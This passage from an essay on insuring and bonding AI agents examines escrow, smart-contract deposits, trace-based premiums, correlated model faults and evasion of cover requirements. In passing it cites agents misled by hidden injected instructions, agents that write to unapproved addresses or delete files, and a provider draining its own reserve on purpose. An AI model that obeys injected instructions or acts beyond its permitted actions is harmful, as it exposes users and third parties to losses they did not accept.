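The networks have also changed how merchants identify buyers. The usual online check, 3-D Secure, relies on data from the customer's device, which an agent often cannot supply. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol replaces this check with a digital signature proving that the network has approved the agent, plus information linking the agent to a customer. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced in March 2026, links the customer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record that everyone can consult in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

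Such records cannot settle disputes about what the customer did not specify. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every limit the traveler set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

American Express has gone further than its competitors by announcing, in April 2026, that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. If American Express pays for these mistakes itself, it has a reason to screen agents the way acquirers screen merchants. It did not explain in the announcement how it would treat the merchant. By contrast, under ChatGPT Wallet's terms, OpenAI does not fund refunds unless the law requires it.

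### Escrow and collateral for a single task

The Agentic Risk Standard would require some money from the agent's provider. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard with a customer who wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy and the provider agree on a deadline, a $2 fee, and what counts as success. Both sign the agreement.
2. Andy pays the $2 into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until an evaluator has judged the result.
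3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes Andy a premium of 20 cents and asks the provider for $1 in collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the $1. If either refuses, Andy can cancel or go ahead at his own risk.
5. The system releases the $10. The agent exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt.
6. The evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the agent succeeded, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the limit of the cover.

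If the entire $10 were lost and the policy covered it, $1 would come from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter. Andy would lose only the 20-cent premium. For a task such as making slides, where the customer risks only the fee, the standard uses escrow alone.

The provider loses its $2 fee and $1 in collateral, but the standard does not require it to repay the underwriter's $9. The arrangement is therefore closer to insurance with a prepaid deductible than to a surety bond, where the bonded party would owe the full amount. A provider with few assets has little to lose unless the underwriter demands much more collateral or charges higher premiums to customers of careless providers.

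Wenyue Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions in which agents lost the customer's money 15 percent of the time on average, though they did not try to match real failure rates. When the premium equaled the expected payout, customers bought cover in about 45 percent of cases, and their average loss fell by 61 percent. When the underwriter charged twice as much, customers bought cover in about 13 percent of cases, and their average loss fell by 24 percent.

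At the lower price, which equaled the expected payout, the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt, which the paper takes as proof that it needs a profit margin. The debt could be bad luck, since that price breaks even on average, but a real underwriter would need a margin to survive such losses and pay its staff. An underwriter that failed to recognize any risk charged nothing, attracted 82 percent of customers, and lost $67,483.

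The number of failures also fell, by 12 to 23 percent depending on the premium, because some providers refused to post collateral and their customers canceled. Each agent in the simulation had a fixed chance of failing, which its provider could not reduce. Collateral therefore kept some risky agents out of the simulated market, but the result is not evidence that it would make the others safer.

### A promise that a program can check

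*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with no insurer, in which users are paid from the provider's own deposit when an agent breaks a promise. The deposit sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed rules. A blockchain is a shared record that no single company can rewrite.

Suppose a provider promises that its email agent will write only to addresses on a list. The provider writes this promise as a rule that a program can check. It deposits 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and sets the payment for a breach at 0.1 ether, or about $270 at the exchange rate implied by the paper's fee figures. The smart contract stores digital fingerprints of the rule and the list, so the provider cannot change either one after a complaint without being detected.

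While the agent works, software records each action, its inputs and its result. The provider keeps this log because it may contain private messages, but the software sends the user a signed fingerprint after every entry and regularly posts fingerprints to the blockchain. If the provider later edits the log, it will no longer match those fingerprints.

A user who discovers that the agent wrote to a stranger files a challenge and posts a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The smart contract sets aside 0.1 ether from the reserve. The provider then has three days to send the log to a verifier, an independent party that checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the verifier finds a breach, the user gets the 0.1 ether and the bond back. Otherwise, the 0.1 ether returns to the reserve and the provider collects the bond. A provider that sends no log, or an altered one, loses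 the case. This helps users, who normally have to get the evidence from the company they are complaining about.

The payment does not depend on the harm, so the user would receive the same 0.1 ether for a misdirected lunch invitation as for a leaked contract worth millions. Each session can also produce only one payment per promise, so an agent that writes to 500 strangers in one session costs its provider no more than an agent that writes to one.

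Cheng Hua and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from three standard tests of agents.

| Test | Runs with a breach | Detected from ordinary records | Detected from fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders trick the agent with hidden instructions | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| Airline and retail customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 8 | 38% | 38% |

Across all three tests, the system detected 64 percent of the runs with a breach, or 80 percent when the researchers changed the software to record more, such as the user's approval of each action. The average is high mainly because a list of permitted recipients works well against the attacks. Customer service is probably closer to most deployers' everyday problems, and there the system missed four-fifths of the faulty runs without the extra records. At that rate, a provider that promised 0.1 ether would pay an average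 of only 0.018 ether per faulty session, even if users challenged every breach. A larger promised payment could make up for the missed breaches, but it would also make false claims more tempting.

The system raised false alarms in about 7 percent of runs without a breach. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and included her address in the request. The program flagged the message because her address was not on its list. A dishonest user could try this deliberately to collect the payment. Cheng Hua and colleagues accept this because, they argue, an agent should follow its rules whatever the user asks.

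These figures also depend on three language models, whose majority vote decided which customer-service and office runs contained a breach. The vote agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs, but it found only one of the five breaches that the reviewers identified in the office runs.

In a trial on a working blockchain, the researchers filed 16 challenges against agents that wrote files. The system gave the wrong verdict once, when the provider deleted an entry before its fingerprint reached the blockchain and the user had not saved a signed copy. With a saved copy, the user won the same case. Recording a session cost less than a cent in fees, and filing a challenge cost about half a cent.

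### When claims exceed the reserve

The email provider's reserve of 1 ether covers ten payments of 0.1 ether. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent write to strangers in 25 sessions, each with a different user, and all 25 users file valid challenges. The first ten to file receive their payments. The other 15 get their bonds back, but they are still owed a total of 1.5 ether, which the smart contract can pay only if the provider or someone else adds money.

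Paying in the order of filing favors users who happen to check their sent mail early. The surety bond in the earlier purchasing agent example would instead divide the money among all valid claims, so each of the 25 users would receive 0.04 ether. That is fairer to users who notice late, but everyone has to wait until the claims deadline passes.

Users can look up the reserve before each session, but someone else's claim may empty it afterward. A provider that knows a reliable way to make its agent break the promise could also empty the reserve on purpose, by posing as a user and filing claims to take back its deposit before the real victims file theirs. Cheng Hua and colleagues reply that the drained reserve would be public, so a provider could do this only once before losing its reputation. That risk will not deter a company that plans to close and reopen under a new name, unless the new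 company can be traced to the old one.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes another design, called Recourse, which allows a new action only if the deposit covers everything already at risk plus the most the new action could cost. This would protect all 25 email users, but it would severely limit the number of sessions. Users have up to 30 days after a session to challenge it. If each session counted against the reserve for that long, 1 ether would support only about ten sessions a month.

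### Locked money compared with a surety bond

A locked reserve can pay much faster than a surety because the money is already set aside, whereas a surety has to decide whether to pay. In the tests, the verifier took about a third of a second to check a log of 10,000 entries, so most of the delay comes from the three days the provider is allowed for sending the log. By comparison, a homeowner claiming on a contractor's bond in Washington State has to sue and win first.

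The main cost of posting cash as security is that the provider cannot use the money for anything else. Suppose a provider needs $300,000 of security and could earn 8 percent a year by investing it in its business. Locking it up costs $24,000 a year, less any interest on the deposit. A surety charging 3 percent would cost $9,000 and leave the provider its cash. A startup with only $200,000 could not post the deposit, but it might get the bond if its founders promised to repay the surety for any claims it paid.

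Two proposals would reduce the amount of money a provider has to lock up. The Agentic Risk Standard has an underwriter cover most of the risk, so the provider locks up only part of the sum. Recourse lets a surety post the deposit on the provider's behalf. This would combine the surety's judgment with quick payment, but the surety would presumably charge more because its own money would be locked up.

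Cheng Hua and colleagues also mention restaking, in which one deposit backs several commitments at once. This is cheap as long as the commitments fail at different times. If $300,000 backs the promises of ten companies whose agents use the same model, one bad update could leave the victims of all ten sharing that $300,000. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) finds that reusing deposits increases total exposure and that diversification cannot remove the risk of a common failure.

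Locked reserves also cover only what someone can verify. A program can check an address or a price limit, but not whether an agent chose a sensible hotel. It may even miss obvious damage. If an agent deletes files by typing a command, the program can check whether the user approved the command but not which files it erased. Cheng Hua and colleagues want developers to build agents that record approvals and important actions in a form that programs can read. Keeping such records produced most of the improvement in the customer-service test, and would also help sureties and insurers settle claims.

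Recourse sends less clear-cut claims to human arbitrators and excludes some kinds of harm, including leaked data and irreversible transfers. It would not cover the email agent's promise, because nobody can predict how much a leaked message might cost. Verifiable Agent Insurance can cover the promise only by setting a fixed payment without measuring the loss.

A verifier can also make mistakes or take bribes. In the working version of Verifiable Agent Insurance, users and providers have to trust it. The designers suggest replacing it with a cryptographic proof that the check ran correctly. This would prevent a dishonest verdict, but it would not fix a badly written rule or reveal actions that the provider left out of the agent's log. Using another AI system as the evaluator is also risky. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI systems checking one another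 create false confidence because they tend to share blind spots.

Recourse relies on outsiders to catch false claims. For a limited time, anyone can dispute a claim by posting a bond, and the winner takes the loser's bond. If each side posts $100 and checking the evidence costs $40, an outsider needs at least a 70 percent chance of winning to break even. If each side posts only $40, an outsider cannot profit even when certain to win. Small claims may therefore go unchecked. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this will remain a weakness until somebody pays people to watch.

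None of this strictly requires a blockchain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and tried to undo mistakes. Ordinary escrow with the same payout rules did equally well. The blockchain matters when users do not trust any company to hold the money or to pay it out. A state that already supervises escrow companies could get most of the benefit by letting one of them hold the reserve in dollars, which would also avoid the risk that the price of ether falls just before a claim.

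The design does not adequately protect people outside the transaction. If the email agent sends a patient's medical records to a stranger, only the clinic using the agent can file a challenge, because the smart contract pays only claimants registered before the session began. The clinic could collect 0.1 ether while the patient got nothing. Wenyue Hua and colleagues leave open which failures should go to the courts instead. The patient would have to sue, and could recover money from the reserve only if a court could reach it.

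## How much cover to require, and from whom

Suppose an AI agent buys groceries for 10,000 customers, and a faulty update makes it place a wrong $100 order for each of them, costing them $1,000,000 in total. A $25,000 bond like the one California requires of contractors would pay each customer $2.50. A flat requirement of $1,000,000 would cover the loss, but it would also apply to a deployer with 20 customers, who could lose only $2,000 in the same way.

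### Scaling the requirement

A regulator could instead scale the cover to an agent's yearly purchases, to its spending limits, or to the most it could lose before someone stops it. These rules give different results for different agents. Suppose the grocery agent can spend up to $100 per customer, places at most 2,500 orders an hour, and buys $52 million of food a year. A second agent buys equipment for 20 companies. It can spend up to $50,000 for each, places at most two orders an hour, and buys $2.4 million of goods a year.

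| Rule | Cover for the grocery agent | Cover for the equipment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 percent of yearly purchases | $520,000 | $24,000 |
| Total of all spending limits | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Largest loss if stopping the agent takes 4 hours | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Largest loss if stopping it takes 30 minutes | $125,000 | $50,000 |

Yearly purchases are easy to check against payment records, but they reflect ordinary business. If cover were based on them, the equipment deployer's policy would pay less than half the cost of one bad $50,000 order. Spending limits reflect the risk of such an order, and a payment company can enforce them. But the equipment agent would need ten hours to use up all its limits, and someone would probably notice before then.

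The last rule sets cover at the most an agent can spend per hour times the hours needed to stop it, up to the total of its limits, so a deployer that can stop failures sooner needs less cover. If the grocery deployer installs a brake that works within 30 minutes instead of four hours, it needs $875,000 less cover, which saves $26,250 a year at a premium of 3 percent. The regulator would have to test the brake, for instance by feeding bad orders to a copy of the agent and timing the response. Losses can still be large when a failure is stopped quickly, as Knight Capital's were after 45 minutes of faulty trading.

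This rule seems the best starting point, but it accounts only for spending. An agent that can delete a customer's database needs extra cover for the lost data, unless there is a backup the agent cannot reach.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest a minimum level of insurance with premiums that depend on how autonomous an agent is. They would measure autonomy inside the model, by how firmly it holds its preferences, how much it does without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They have not yet tested the approach. Even if it works, it would be a better guide to how likely a failure is than to how much it would cost, because a stubborn agent with a $50 limit can lose less than a cautious one with a $50,000 limit.

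### Estimating losses from activity logs

Insurers have few past claims involving AI agents, but agents leave detailed logs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) proposes estimating losses from those logs, a method called trace-economic underwriting. Insurers would price each task for each customer separately, because a model that is harmless in a test can cause ruinous losses at a bank.

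The method sorts each action in the log into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It then scores how hard the action is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it occurred, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero. A formula combines the scores into a probability of failure, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions. Finally, the method estimates the customer's loss and subtracts whatever the policy would not pay.

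In one example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then alters a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, but altering the database without a rehearsal raises the estimated chance of failure from about 6 to 23 percent. The final estimate is 22.1 percent, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324 because it includes a charge for unusually large losses. Few deployers would pay 42 percent of the possible loss to insure one task, so the price gives them a strong reason to rehearse the change first.

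Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customers, whose average exposed assets ranged from $2,000 to $250,000. On average, a single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by $17,700 per task, while prices based on the logs differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid so much that they would leave, and the price for the rest would rise.

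The paper also used 1,000 real logs from coding agents and assigned a type of customer to each. Reviewing a task only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, to about $3,100. This required reviewing 19 percent of tasks. Stopping every action on a list of dangerous types required reviewing 26 percent of tasks and left a loss of about $5,000.

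None of the losses came from real claims, so these results are weaker than they look. In the simulation, the same hidden probability of failure generated both the log and the expected loss, so the log was bound to be informative. For the real logs, the rules that estimated the losses also helped set the prices. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but does not confirm the dollar amounts.

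Checking the scores against actual failures is a better test. Given one failed and one successful coding run, the method rated the failed one riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That accuracy is too low to set an individual deployer's premium with much confidence, though data from real claims could improve the predictions.

Xu and colleagues would use the method only for agents with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. A purchasing agent qualifies, but a general assistant that invents its own tasks does not. Logs also show only what an agent has done. If an agent can delete a database but never has, its logs won't show that risk. A regulator should therefore base the amount of cover on the agent's permissions and let insurers use the logs to set the price.

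### When one fault hits every deployer

Suppose a surety backs 1,000 deployers for $25,000 each and cannot recover the money from a deployer that fails. If each deployer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the surety can expect ten failures a year, at a cost of $250,000. More than 20 failures, costing over $500,000, would occur less than once in 500 years.

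If all 1,000 deployers use the same model, one fault in it could cost the surety $25 million at once. If such a fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and nothing else goes wrong, the average cost is still $250,000 a year, but the surety pays nothing in most years and $25 million in a bad one.

The surety needs far more capital to survive the bad year. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk, $500,000 of capital costs $40 per deployer and $25 million costs $2,000. Adding the expected loss of $250 brings the premium to about $290 with the smaller amount of capital and $2,250 with the larger, before the surety's other expenses.

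Insuring more deployers would not solve this. The standard deviation of the surety's average cost per deployer is about $79 if failures are independent, and it shrinks as more deployers join, but with a common fault it stays at about $2,490 however many there are. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that if a common fault has probability q and raises the average loss from μ₀ to μ₁, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)² as the number of customers grows.

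The surety could limit its exposure by backing only 100 deployers of each model. One fault would then cost it at most $2.5 million, but with so few leading models, many deployers might not find a surety. The surety could also cap what it pays for any one fault, but then victims would not be fully compensated for the faults that harm the most people.

### Who should pay for a common fault

The developer is usually best placed to prevent a fault in its model, and paying $25 million would not bankrupt a large developer. But under the usual contract cap of one year's fees, 1,000 deployers that each pay $200 a month could recover a total of at most $2.4 million. A law could lift the cap for faults in the model itself. Developers would probably raise their prices, but they would also have more reason to test updates before releasing them.

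Larger losses could exceed what developers can insure. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for extreme losses. These differ from surety bonds in that investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. A developer that looked riskier would have to offer more interest. The money would be ready when victims needed it, but investors would have to judge a danger that insurers cannot yet measure.

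A second option is a shared pool, as in the American nuclear industry. Each nuclear operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute afterwards. The law also caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan in which leading AI developers would share any damages that one of them could not pay, giving each a reason to monitor the others. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review members' incidents. If developers refused to form one, Trout would have the state threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly, probably at higher premiums. Either arrangement would make careful developers pay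 for some of their rivals' mistakes.

A pool of deployers would be much less reliable than a pool of nuclear plants. A nuclear accident usually damages one plant and leaves roughly a hundred others able to contribute, but a fault in a shared model could bankrupt many deployers at once. The pool would therefore need money from developers, or from deployers that use other models. Collecting the money after the event would also be risky, because a software company can close or move more easily than a power plant.

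The third possible source of cover is the state. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest ones. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability has a comparable structure. It requires at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

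State cover can weaken the incentive to take care if its price does not reflect risk. American nuclear operators paid the government a fee based only on a plant's maximum power output, so safer operation did not reduce it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the risk. A scoring system would reward experts for honest answers, and part of the revenue would fund safety research. This could work better than a flat fee, but nobody could check the experts' estimates for disasters that have never happened.

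The law would also have to define which losses the state covers. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that a 2017 cyberattack fell under their exclusion for acts of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, lasted until January 2024.

Developers or private reinsurers could cover the $25 million loss in the example without public money. The state has a stronger case for covering losses in the billions, where private capital runs out.

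### Which deployers and which harms

Requiring deployers to carry insurance encourages them to set spending limits, restrict access and keep backups, none of which a developer can do for them. It also means thousands of separate policies, many for firms that can barely afford one. Requiring cover only from a few leading developers, as Trout prefers for catastrophic risks, would keep small deployers in business but do little to make them careful. A sensible division would have deployers insure their use of an agent and developers insure faults in the model. As with car insurance, the deployer's insurer should pay victims first.

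Requiring cover only for harm to strangers would make policies cheaper, so more deployers could enter the market, but it would leave out the 10,000 grocery customers, who cannot tell a well-tested agent from an untested one. Including consumers would raise prices but give deployers a reason to protect them. Large business customers can judge the risk and negotiate their own terms, so the law could let them give up this protection in return for a lower price.

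Small firms need lower requirements more than they need a complete exemption. Trout reports that professional liability cover for technology companies typically costs 0.3 to 3 percent of the policy limit. At those rates, $1,000,000 of cover costs $3,000 to $30,000 a year, and $125,000 costs $375 to $3,750. Cover for AI agents will probably cost more at first, and an insurer may refuse a policy if the premium is too small to justify the paperwork.

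The law could exempt agents that cannot cause more than $10,000 in losses before someone stops them. This would let people try new products cheaply, but it would do nothing to make the poorest deployers more careful. A deployer with a possible loss of $1 million could also avoid the requirement by splitting its customers among 100 companies, each with a possible loss of $10,000. To prevent this, the regulator should add together the possible losses of companies that have the same owners or use the same agent.

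Large firms could cover themselves. A bank with billions in assets already pays for its agents' mistakes, so a policy would do little to make it more careful and might make it less so. If it goes uninsured, it saves the premium but gains an advantage over smaller competitors that have to buy cover. The bank should also have to guarantee the debts of any subsidiary that runs the agent. A captive insurer is a poor substitute because it moves the bank's money from one account to another, as CSIS observes of captives in general.

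Requiring everyone who sends an agent shopping to buy a policy would be impractical. Most of the losses would fall on the users themselves, and many would give up the agent rather than fill in the forms. The company that provides the agent could instead buy one policy for all its users, which would give it a reason to set safe spending limits by default. All users, including careful ones, would bear the cost, and some free services might close. People who run their own agents would have no provider to insure them. The law could require them to buy cover only if they use the agent for business or let it spend above a certain amount, but those who ignored the rule would be hard to find.

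### Preventing evasion

The higher the requirement, the more a deployer gains by avoiding it. If a deployer moves its agent to a shell company, as some oil producers do with old wells, the new company should have to hold full cover before it runs the agent. Requiring the owners to promise repayment would also help, because the promise would still bind them at their next company, but it would deter some honest founders.

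Payment companies and large marketplaces could check for cover, much as ports refuse uninsured tankers. A public register would show how much cover each deployment has and when it expires. Before approving a purchase, the payment company would check that the cover was active and that the agent had not reached its limit. The law could make the payment company liable for losses if it skipped the check.

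Payment checks would also apply to foreign deployers that a local court cannot reach, as long as they need to pay local sellers. Their cover would have to come from an insurer or surety that the court can reach. An error in the register could suddenly shut down a legitimate business, so deployers would need a quick way to correct it. Payment checks would miss an agent that deletes data without buying anything, but cloud providers could check those agents before giving them access to customers' systems.

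A deployer might buy a policy to get registered and then stop paying for it. Insurers should have to notify the register before a policy ends, so that payment companies can block the agent on the day it ends. A deployer might also choose a cheap policy from an insurer too weak to pay large claims. Trout suggests accepting only insurers with a strong financial rating, which would make cover safer but leave fewer companies to buy it from.

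Some claims will arrive after a deployer has closed. Many liability policies are "claims-made", meaning they pay only if the victim claims while the policy is in force or during an agreed extension. Suppose an agent overcharges a restaurant in May, the deployer closes in June, and the restaurant notices in August. A claims-made policy that ended in June without an extension would pay nothing. An "occurrence" policy would pay because the mistake happened while it was in force, but insurers charge more when claims can arrive years later.

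For purchasing agents, the law could require a claims-made policy with a two-year extension that the deployer pays for at the start. Two years should be long enough for most customers to notice a bad order. The insurer would also have to pay the deductible and then try to recover it from the deployer, because a deployer that has gone out of business cannot pay it.
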